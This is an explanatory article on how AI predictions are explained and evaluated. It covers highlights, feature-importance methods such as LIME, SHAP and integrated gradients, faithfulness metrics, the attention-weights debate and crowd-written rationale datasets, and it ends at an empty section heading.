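# Free-text rationales and other explanations of AI predictions, and how they are tested with people

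## What it means to explain a prediction

An explanation of an AI prediction is an account of why a system produced a particular output. These systems are mostly classifiers and language models. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" and "not spam". A language model produces text by computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, given the text so far, then selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating. It can also classify inputs if prompted to answer with the name of a category. Both kinds of system compute their output by arithmetic on a very large number of values set during training, and nobody can tell from those values why a particular email was marked as spam.

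A local explanation accounts for a single output. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of written explanations, phrases the question it answers as "why is [input] assigned [label]?" A global explanation describes the patterns a system follows in general. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives an example of each. A rejected loan applicant wants the reason for that one decision, while a scientist studying which features govern how galaxies form wants the general pattern.

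A program can be accurate while relying on irrelevant features. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) retells the case of a program that sorted documents into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of them right. Closer inspection showed that it was relying on words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that some systems don't need explaining, either because their errors do little harm or because they have been validated over a long period of real use. They give postal code sorting as an example. They think explanations are needed when the people who built a system could not write down everything they wanted from it. A lender, for example, may want fair loan decisions but have no definition of fairness that a program could apply.

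### One case in four formats

Much of the research on written explanations uses a task called natural language inference. The system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must choose one of three labels. "Entailment" means the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" means it is definitely not true, and "neutral" means it might be true. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains 570,000 labeled pairs. Camburu and colleagues paid crowd workers to write a justification for each label, and called the result e-SNLI.

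In one of its pairs, the premise is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track", the hypothesis is "A white race dog runs around his yard", and the label is contradiction. The table gives an explanation of that label in four formats. The free-text rationale comes from e-SNLI, and the other three entries, including all the numbers, are invented for illustration.

| Format | Explanation of the label "contradiction" |
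|---|---|
| Highlight | "track" in the premise, "yard" in the hypothesis |
| Feature importance (invented scores) | track +0.41, yard +0.37, around +0.06, white 0.00, runs −0.05 |
| Free-text rationale | "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." |
| Structured explanation (chain of facts) | (1) The dog is on a race track. (2) Race tracks are not in private yards. (3) Both sentences describe the same dog at the same moment. (4) So the dog is not in his yard. |

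Wiegreffe and Marasović sort textual explanations into three classes. Highlights are words, phrases or whole sentences taken from the input. Free-text explanations can use any words, so they can bring in information that the input lacks. Structured explanations are also in ordinary language but must follow some constraint, such as a required chain of facts or a fixed set of inference rules. The scheme has no separate class for importance scores, presumably because it covers what people write when asked for reasons, and people don't score every word. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats the scores as a kind of highlight. Scores can be turned into a highlight by keeping the highest ones, but this loses their size and sign. In the invented example, "runs" counts slightly against contradiction, presumably because the dog runs in both sentences,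 and a highlight can't show that.

Sun's own list for current language models adds chain of thought, the reasoning trace that a model generates before its answer. Researchers introduced it to get more accurate answers. People began using it as an explanation when they noticed that it looks like one.

The formats differ in how much they leave to the reader. Someone who sees only "track" and "yard" must supply the fact that connects them. The rationale supplies that fact but leaves out others. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) points out that people's explanations typically cover part of a mechanism and omit the rest of the deduction. The worker left out the assumption in step 3 of the chain. Without it there is no contradiction, because a race dog can run on a track in the morning and in a yard in the afternoon. The worker also wrote "usually", which is weaker than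 the label's "definitely not true". The chain lets a reader check each step separately, but it is four times as long and rather tedious.

Highlighting words in the input cannot explain some labels. In another e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a woman standing behind a child in a swing, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The label is neutral because no word in the premise establishes that the two are related. A worker could write "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", but no set of highlighted words can express this. Wiegreffe and Marasović make the same point about a dataset of online comments, some of which are labeled "no attack" because they contain no insults, which highlighting cannot show.

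Two other kinds of explanation fall outside these formats. An example-based explanation presents other cases, such as earlier sentence pairs that resemble the current one and have the same label. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) lists a series of examples as a format alongside feature weights and rationales. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if the hypothesis had been that the dog was on a track, the label would have been entailment. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) is about this kind of explanation.

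### Plausibility and faithfulness

The sentence about race tracks and yards was written by a crowd worker, who received the two sentences and the label and explained why the label fits. No model was involved, so the explanation does not describe what any model did. When a model prints the same sentence next to its own prediction, readers will naturally take it as a report on the model, but showing that it is one requires separate evidence.

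*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's prediction. Plausibility therefore depends on the reader, while faithfulness depends on the model, so the same sentence can be faithful for one model's output and unfaithful for another's. An explanation of a wrong prediction can still be plausible, and it is faithful if it accurately describes how the model made the mistake.

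Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference between plausibility and faithfulness with a system in which an extra component, trained on human-written explanations, writes a justification after the prediction. The training rewards text that resembles what a person would write, but doesn't tie it to the computation behind the prediction. The justification therefore tends to be plausible but isn't guaranteed to be faithful.

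SNLI shows one way this can go wrong. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It labelled about 67% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. The clues come from the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. When asked for a sentence that contradicts a photo caption, many of them used "nobody", "no" or "never". More recently, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar shortcuts in pairs that language models wrote, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again finds negation words among the strongest cues for contradiction in SNLI.

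Gururangan and colleagues print a pair whose premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis is that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks", and the label is contradiction. Suppose that a classifier outputs "contradiction" only because the hypothesis contains "not", and that an attached text generator adds: "Someone who is selling sticks takes money for them." The label is correct and the rationale is a good argument for it, but it is a false account of how the classifier reached its output. This matters when the classifier is given a new hypothesis, "The woman is not alone", which is true because she is talking to two men. A reader who believed the rationale would expect the classifier to get it right, but the classifier would output "contradiction" again.

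The faithful explanation would have been "the hypothesis contains the word 'not'". That is a terrible reason for the label, and a panel of readers would probably rate it below the sentence about taking money. But only from the faithful explanation could they have learned that the model was relying on that word.

Camburu and colleagues had some reason to hope that rationales would be harder to produce by shortcut than labels. When they gave a network only the hypotheses, it produced about 7 correct explanations per 100, compared with 66 correct labels. But in that experiment, both the explanation and the label had to come from the hypothesis alone. A generator that sees the premise as well can produce a good rationale even when the label is still based on a shortcut such as the word "not".

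How much this matters depends on what the reader does with the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to look further, whereas an implausible one would at least invite doubt. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter and simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will not match the computation for some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for measures of degree, which could show whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and type of input.

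### Four questions for an evaluation

Whether an explanation is good depends on what people want it for, and Sun concludes that no single format or measure suffices for every purpose. Four more specific questions can be answered.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and the evidence for this has to come from the model. If "track" and "yard" determined the label for the race dog, deleting them should change or at least weaken the prediction, and deleting "white" should not.

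Simulatability is how well an explanation helps people predict the model's output. To test it, an observer studies the explanation, then receives an input and guesses the output. The guess counts as correct if it matches what the model does, even where the model is wrong. In the bamboo case, the explanation about "not" would do well on this test and the explanation about money would do badly.

*Does it help people answer the question themselves?* This test measures the person's own accuracy on the task, or human utility. Someone unsure about the woman and the child in the swing may get the label right after reading that "child" does not imply "daughter". The result does not depend on whether a model used that fact, or whether a model was involved at all.

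Some tests measure whether an explanation helps people judge if the AI is right. Each person sees an AI answer and must accept or reject it, so the test needs wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a model labels the swing pair "entailment" and adds that a woman who watches a child on a swing is the child's mother. Some readers will notice that this doesn't follow, but others will find the scene so familiar that they accept the label, and for them the explanation has caused overreliance. An explanation that makes people accept every answer more readily helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong, so a higher acceptance rate alone doesn't show that people are judging better.

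An explanation that succeeds on one of these questions may fail on another. Jacovi and Goldberg give the extreme example of a fictional system that explains its outputs by displaying scores over the input words. The high scores fall on random content words when the output is correct and on random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users soon trust the sensible-looking displays and reject the odd ones, and they make better decisions. They are right to use the displays, even though every score is false as a description of the model. The explanations therefore succeed on the fourth question but fail on the first.

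Plausibility is not one of the four answers because it concerns the impression an explanation makes, and researchers mostly measure it as a stand-in for something else. They ask people to rate explanations, or they count how many of a model's highlighted words a human annotator also marked. These ratings and counts are easy to collect, but researchers have to check in each case whether they track any of the four answers.

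### Tests with and without people

The same question can also get a more or less realistic test. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation.

At the most demanding level of testing, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, the people who would use the system do the real task with it. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose patients with and without it, and the researcher counts their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by people, since an AI explanation may be better than none but still much worse than a colleague's. These experiments are slow and expensive.

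Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks, so that lay participants can replace specialists. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, they see the input, the output and the explanation, and must work out how to change the input to get a different output. Choosing between explanations measures little more than plausibility, whereas the two simulation tasks measure whether participants have learned anything about the model.

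Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy, such as how few features an explanation uses, on the theory that shorter explanations are easier to follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, but they leave open which proxies to use. Tests of faithfulness also belong at this level. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

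Research papers rarely reach the upper two levels. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords on explainability and interpretability, of which 128 (0.7%) included any kind of study with people. Many of the 18,254 may have made no claims about human readers, so the share is probably higher among those that did. In language research, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes application-grounded evaluation as rare because it is time-consuming and each application needs its own study.

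*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) replaces the human participants with a cheaper substitute, a language model that reads the explanation and predicts the answers of the model being explained. This makes the test functionally grounded rather than human-grounded, which again raises Doshi-Velez and Kim's question about proxies. An explanation that helps a language model predict another model may not help a person do so, and only an experiment with people can show whether it does.

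## Highlights and feature importance scores

The simplest way to score a word is to delete it, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "not good" a 0.2 probability of being positive. Without "not", the probability is 0.9, so "not" scores 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. Without "good", the probability is 0.4, so "good" scores 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2.

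Researchers call this method leave-one-out. The negative score for "good" is correct for this review, where "good" comes after "not", even though the word on its own raises the probability by 0.4. A word's effect depends on which other words are present, and the methods below differ mainly in how they deal with that.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which deletes words in random combinations. The program makes several thousand copies of the text, each with a different random set of words missing, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear model to the results. This is a formula that starts from a constant and adds a fixed amount for each word that is present, and those amounts are the scores. Copies that are closer to the original text count for more in the fit. In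 symbols, LIME picks the linear model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the model's output for a copy z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which words the copy kept. The weight π(z) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original text x grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and for text, Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of words that get a score.

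LIME assumes that the model behaves roughly linearly near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if it doesn't, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind, though the error of the fit can help detect this. The assumption fails for "not good", where no linear formula reproduces all four probabilities. If all four versions of the review count equally, the best fit gives −0.4 to "not" and +0.1 to "good", and it predicts 0.35 for the full review, where the model outputs 0.2. If σ is very small, the empty text hardly counts, and the scores approach −0.7 and −0.2. The sign of the score for "good" therefore depends on σ, which the user chooses, and nothing about the classifier determines the right value.

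LIME can reveal problems in a classifier even when its approximation is crude. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to find that the Christianity and atheism classifier relied on the word "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The rule is to add the players one at a time, note how much each one changes the total, and average each player's changes over all possible orders. When the players are two words, there are two orders to average over.

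| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.5 to 0.4: −0.1 | 0.4 to 0.2: −0.2 |
| "good" first | 0.9 to 0.2: −0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9: +0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.4 | +0.1 |

For any number of words, the score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where F is the set of all the words and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change that i makes when it joins the words in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before i.

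Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores must add up to the model's output minus its output with no words (here 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3). A word missing from the input must score zero. And if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whichever other words are present, its score must not fall. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee the first and third properties. Lundberg and Lee derive other weights that do, so LIME's kind of regression can compute Shapley values.

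None of this accounts for the interaction between "not" and "good." On their own, the words shift the probability by −0.1 and +0.4, so without an interaction the full review would get 0.8, but it gets 0.2. The interaction causes this difference of −0.6, which the Shapley value splits equally between the two words. A reader who sees +0.1 next to "good" would expect the probability to fall to 0.1 if someone deleted that word, but it would rise to 0.4. A different classifier in which the two words don't interact could produce the same scores of −0.4 and +0.1.

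The formula also requires a value for f(S), the output when only some of the words are present, but most models cannot take an input with gaps. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the model's average output over inputs that share the features in S. That average is hard to compute, so programs often assume that features are independent and fill the gaps without regard to the remaining words. This assumption is poor for language, because neighboring words depend heavily on one another. Programs can also assume that the model is linear and put an average value in each gap. The number of subsets doubles with every added word and passes a million at 20 words, so programs use only a sample of them.

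### Integrated gradients

LIME and SHAP can treat the model as a black box, while gradient methods need access to its internals. A neural network turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. Gradients can miss features that matter. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though setting the input to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

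Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by measuring the gradient along a whole path. They choose a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or an all-zero embedding, and move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x. The score of input number i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

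where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, far fewer than exact Shapley values need.

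The method assumes that the baseline is neutral and that the network behaves sensibly along the path. These are strong assumptions for text, because a point halfway between the zero embedding and the embedding of "good" does not correspond to a word, and the network may not have been trained on anything like it.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even when both are calculated exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one along the entire path from the baseline to the inputs. The Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

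### Selecting words before predicting

All these scores are post-hoc explanations of a model that has read the whole text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, instead built the highlight into the model. One network, the selector, picks some of the words. A second, the predictor, receives only those words and outputs the prediction. Nobody tells the selector which words to pick. The two networks train together to minimize

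(prediction − correct value)² + λ₁ · (number of words selected) + λ₂ · (number of switches between selected and unselected)

The second term keeps the highlight short, and the third favors phrases over scattered words. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these two terms count.

Lei and colleagues trained the system on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. Of the words it selected for appearance, 96% were in sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that used attention weights. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, discussed below, calls this a fairly easy test, because reviews often cover each aspect in a single sentence that clearly praises or criticizes it.

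The design is attractive because it offers what *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes as a "certification of exclusion", meaning that a word outside the highlight cannot have contributed to the prediction. This is true of the predictor, but the selector has read the entire text and can pass on what it found through its choice of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives an example with two labels. The selector works out the label itself, then picks the first word of the text for one label and the last word for the other. The predictor learns this code and is always right, even though the one-word highlight explains nothing.

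Something similar happens in real training. One negative review in the same paper calls a beer "really cloudy" and compares it to swamp water. A version of the system whose selector also received a predicted label highlighted ". looks", "no" and "no". To prevent this, the paper adds a third network that predicts the label from the words left over, and trains the selector to make those predictions wrong. If the selector picks only a full stop, "swamp water" is left over and the third network can still predict the label. With this addition, the highlight became "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

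Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, look for such codes with a separate predictor, trained to handle any subset of the input. Because it wasn't trained alongside the selector, it hasn't learned the code, and its predictions from a meaningless highlight are no better than guesses. Another solution is to train the two networks separately from the start. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) takes highlights from importance scores and trains an independent predictor on them, partly because joint training is unstable. The problem persists with modern networks. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which selectors and predictors built from pretrained language models produced poor rationales.

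### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets with human highlights and proposed two measures of faithfulness that researchers still use. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

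A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it takes away what the model relied on. It should have *low* sufficiency, because the highlighted words alone should give nearly the same output. For "not good", the model predicts negative with a probability of 0.8. If the highlight is "not", removing it leaves "good", which lowers that probability to 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Keeping only "not" gives 0.6, so sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the highlight is "good", comprehensiveness is 0.2 and sufficiency is 0.7, so "not" is the better highlight on both measures.

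People get confused about whether high or low scores are better on these measures, and the convention differs between papers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses the same two names for measures on which a good explanation has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness.

For importance scores, DeYoung and colleagues take the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the results. On e-SNLI, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.44, simple gradients 0.18, attention weights 0.11 and random scores 0.08. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against documents, LIME reached 0.21, while attention (0.037) was barely above random scores (0.034). LIME has an advantage on this measure because it calculates its scores by deleting words, which is also how comprehensiveness tests them.

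The ranking changes when methods are judged by agreement with human highlights, a measure of plausibility. On movie reviews, attention matched the human highlights better than LIME did, although LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness.

Both measures have a serious weakness, which Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed out for images. Deleting part of an input can produce something unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Deleting "track" from the premise about the race dog leaves "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the". A drop in confidence could mean that the model needed the word, or that it handles broken sentences badly. Comparing with random deletions helps, because those break sentences too, but it can't fully separate the two explanations, since deleting a noun may damage a sentence more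 than deleting an adjective.

One remedy is to retrain the model on the shortened texts, but that tests a different model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful only if they predict what happens when words are masked and the model's training included masked text. Requiring such training is sensible, but it excludes many models that people want to explain.

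### The dispute over attention weights

Many networks compute importance-like numbers as part of making a prediction. An attention mechanism gives each position in the text a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses them to average the network's internal representations of the words. The weights require no extra computation, and researchers often displayed them as explanations.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, objected on two grounds. They first compared how attention and gradients rank the words in a text, using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 on newsgroup posts to 0.47 on hospital records. For simpler networks that process each word separately, it was between 0.48 and 0.84. DeYoung and colleagues suggest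 this is probably because a recurrent network mixes information from neighboring words into each position, so a weight on the position of "waste" applies to its neighbors as well as to the word itself.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models and kept everything else fixed. For one negative movie review, the original weights concentrated on "waste". They found other weights that concentrated on "was" and gave practically the same prediction. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction.

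Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the second argument. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that were trained together with the rest of the network, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each review, don't come from any actual trained model. They also argued that attention provides *an* explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

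To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original models' predictions with different attention weights. The models succeeded, but their weights could not differ as much from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had. Wiegreffe and Pinter then passed the weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. They measured its performance with F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. On movie reviews, the network scored 0.91 with the original model's weights, 0.86 with equal weights and 0.70 with weights from an imitating model. They also remarked that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", having found that the original models did almost as well with equal weights on two news datasets.

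The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. But a word can help predict the label even if this particular model didn't rely on it, so the result with the simple network is weak evidence of faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that the imitating models should make anyone looking for the one true interpretation cautious.

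*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful scores for input words would use attention, when gradient and deletion methods exist for that purpose. It is hard to think of a good answer. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, judges the debate over attention unlikely to end soon. The experiments used networks with a single attention layer, but current language models have many layers with several sets of weights in each, so there is no longer one obvious set to display.

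### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. One data scientist described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted as a reason for the denial under one method and as a reason against it under another.

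Krishna and colleagues developed measures of how much two explanations agree. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of features that two top-k lists have in common, so two lists of five that share three features score 0.6. They applied the measures to six explanation methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. In a further study, 24 data scientists chose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favorite method, or did not know how to choose.

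*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that much of this disagreement arises because the methods calculate different quantities. For the review "not good", leave-one-out gives "good" a score of −0.2 and the Shapley value gives it +0.1, the same kind of conflict as in the loan denial, though both calculations are correct. Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting a word from the finished review, while the Shapley value averages the effect of adding the word over every order in which the review could be put together. The paper therefore advises people to check that two methods explain the same output and treat absent words in the same way before interpreting a conflict between them.

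Different definitions probably don't explain every conflict between explanations. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests six methods for a tendency to favor particular words or positions in the text. It argues that such biases can come from the method, the type of model or the random seed used in training. A user who sees two conflicting explanations would have trouble telling whether the cause is a bias or a difference in definition.

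### Scores for text that a model generates

A classifier has one output to explain, but a language model's answer may run to hundreds of tokens (words or word fragments), each with its own probability. A common solution is to hold the answer fixed and add up the logarithms of those probabilities. The total is then the score to explain, as the probability of "positive" was for the review. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to compare methods on six models. One of the methods, ReAgent, replaces a prompt token with plausible alternatives, which should produce more natural inputs than deleting it.

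Importance scores are also harder to interpret when a model's answer depends on text it has already written. Suppose that a model receives a list of symptoms, writes a few lines of reasoning that end in "this suggests meningitis", and then answers "Meningitis". The scores for the answer may fall mostly on the model's own last line. They accurately explain the final word, but they don't reveal which symptoms led to the diagnosis. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating such scores as if they showed which parts of the prompt led to the answer.

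*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through the generated steps to the prompt. On two datasets and two models of up to 8 billion parameters, its scores did better than a standard baseline in all 40 deletion-type tests, by 11% on average.

Researchers have also applied these tests to larger models, where the same problems remain. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) evaluates scores on models of up to 32 billion parameters by setting to zero the embeddings of either the top-scoring tokens or all the others. These are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and zeroed embeddings are no more natural as input than text with tokens deleted. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies a flaw in tests that keep each token with a probability equal to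 its score. If a method gives higher scores overall, the test keeps more of the text, and the method can appear more faithful for that reason alone.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* notes that removing the relevant sentence from a prompt may change the output little, because the model can write plausible text from what it learned in training. For example, if a prompt says where a famous person was born and the model already learned this in training, deleting that sentence has hardly any effect, whether or not the model used it.

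Scoring single words also works poorly for long prompts. A thousand separate scores are slow to compute and hard to read, and they miss meaning that spans several words. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that lets users group words into larger pieces before scoring them. Participants perceived the resulting explanations as more useful than those from two automatic methods, which is evidence of their plausibility.

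### What a highlight leaves out

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as reasons for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue as a reason against it. A doctor can judge this explanation because doctors know which symptoms flu causes. A patient without that knowledge learns only which entries in the record affected the prediction.

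A highlight also omits the step from the evidence to the conclusion. Two models could both label the race dog pair a contradiction based on the words "track" and "yard". One has learned that race tracks are not usually in people's yards, while the other outputs "contradiction" whenever the two sentences name different places. Their highlights would be identical and equally faithful. But if the hypothesis becomes "A white race dog runs around a stadium", the second model will probably output "contradiction" again, and a reader could not have predicted this from the highlight. Rewriting the highlight as "the model relied on 'track' and 'yard'" does not add the missing step.

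## How free-text rationales are written and generated

Unlike a highlight, a free-text rationale can state the fact that connects "track" and "yard". Until about 2021, most systems that generated rationales learned from thousands of examples written by people, and they reproduced the writers' habits and mistakes. The datasets e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA appear often in this work.

### Rationales written by crowd workers

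e-SNLI has one rationale for each SNLI pair in the training data and three for each pair in the validation and test data. Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 crowd workers and gave them detailed instructions. A worker first highlighted the words that mattered for the label, then wrote a sentence that used at least half of them. The sentence also had to contain other words, because a good explanation has to connect the highlighted ones. It was supposed to make sense on its own, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women". For entailment, workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise. For the other two labels, one reason was enough.

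Some workers still filled in templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which restates the label without giving a reason. Camburu and colleagues listed 56 of these templates, searched the whole dataset for close matches and had 11% of the rationales rewritten. They also graded 1,000 rationales by hand and estimated an error rate of 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailment. Entailment is hard to explain because the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise, leaving the worker little to add.

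*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), which adds rationales to the multiple-choice questions in the CommonsenseQA dataset. One question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Version 1.0 has 8,560 questions with three choices each, and version 1.11 has 10,962 questions with five. Workers received the correct answer, highlighted words in the question and wrote at least four words on why the answer was the most appropriate. Only one worker explained each question.

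In version 1.0, 58% of the rationales contain the correct answer. This can be reasonable, since it is hard to explain why people take trips in their time off without mentioning trips. But some rationales add little to the answer. For a question about the result of applying for a job, the answer is "being employed" and the rationale is "being employed applying for job".

Version 1.11 of CoS-E has worse problems. Wiegreffe and Marasović found the sentence "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" attached to 529 different questions. "Health complications" appears 134 times, once to explain why people fill a printer with ink, and variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear 522 times. Together these make up about 11% of the dataset. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked five raters to judge each of 100 human-written rationales per dataset. Most of the raters accepted the rationale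 in 78% of cases for e-SNLI, but in only 16% for CoS-E.

ECQA (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021) replaces the CoS-E rationales with new ones for the same 10,962 questions. Its annotators also explained why the other choices were wrong. The new rationale for the job question adds an interview as the intermediate step between applying and employment. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) used ECQA in their benchmark instead of CoS-E because CoS-E was too noisy.

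However, not every rationale that follows a template should be removed. Even after the rewriting, e-SNLI rationales largely follow 28 patterns, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that such patterns can be a natural result of the task. "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother" uses the same pattern twice, but it is a good explanation because its writer had to find the two pairs of words that decide the label. In contrast, anyone could fill in "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" by copying both sentences. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend a pilot study of how people explain a task before collecting explanations at scale. If people's explanations share a structure, the annotation form should include it.

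The workers for e-SNLI and CoS-E explained labels they had not chosen. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that someone who doubts a label can at best hypothesize about why it might be right, and at worst guess. A model trained on these datasets therefore learns to argue for a given label, which may be a different skill from explaining a decision.

### The order of rationale and label

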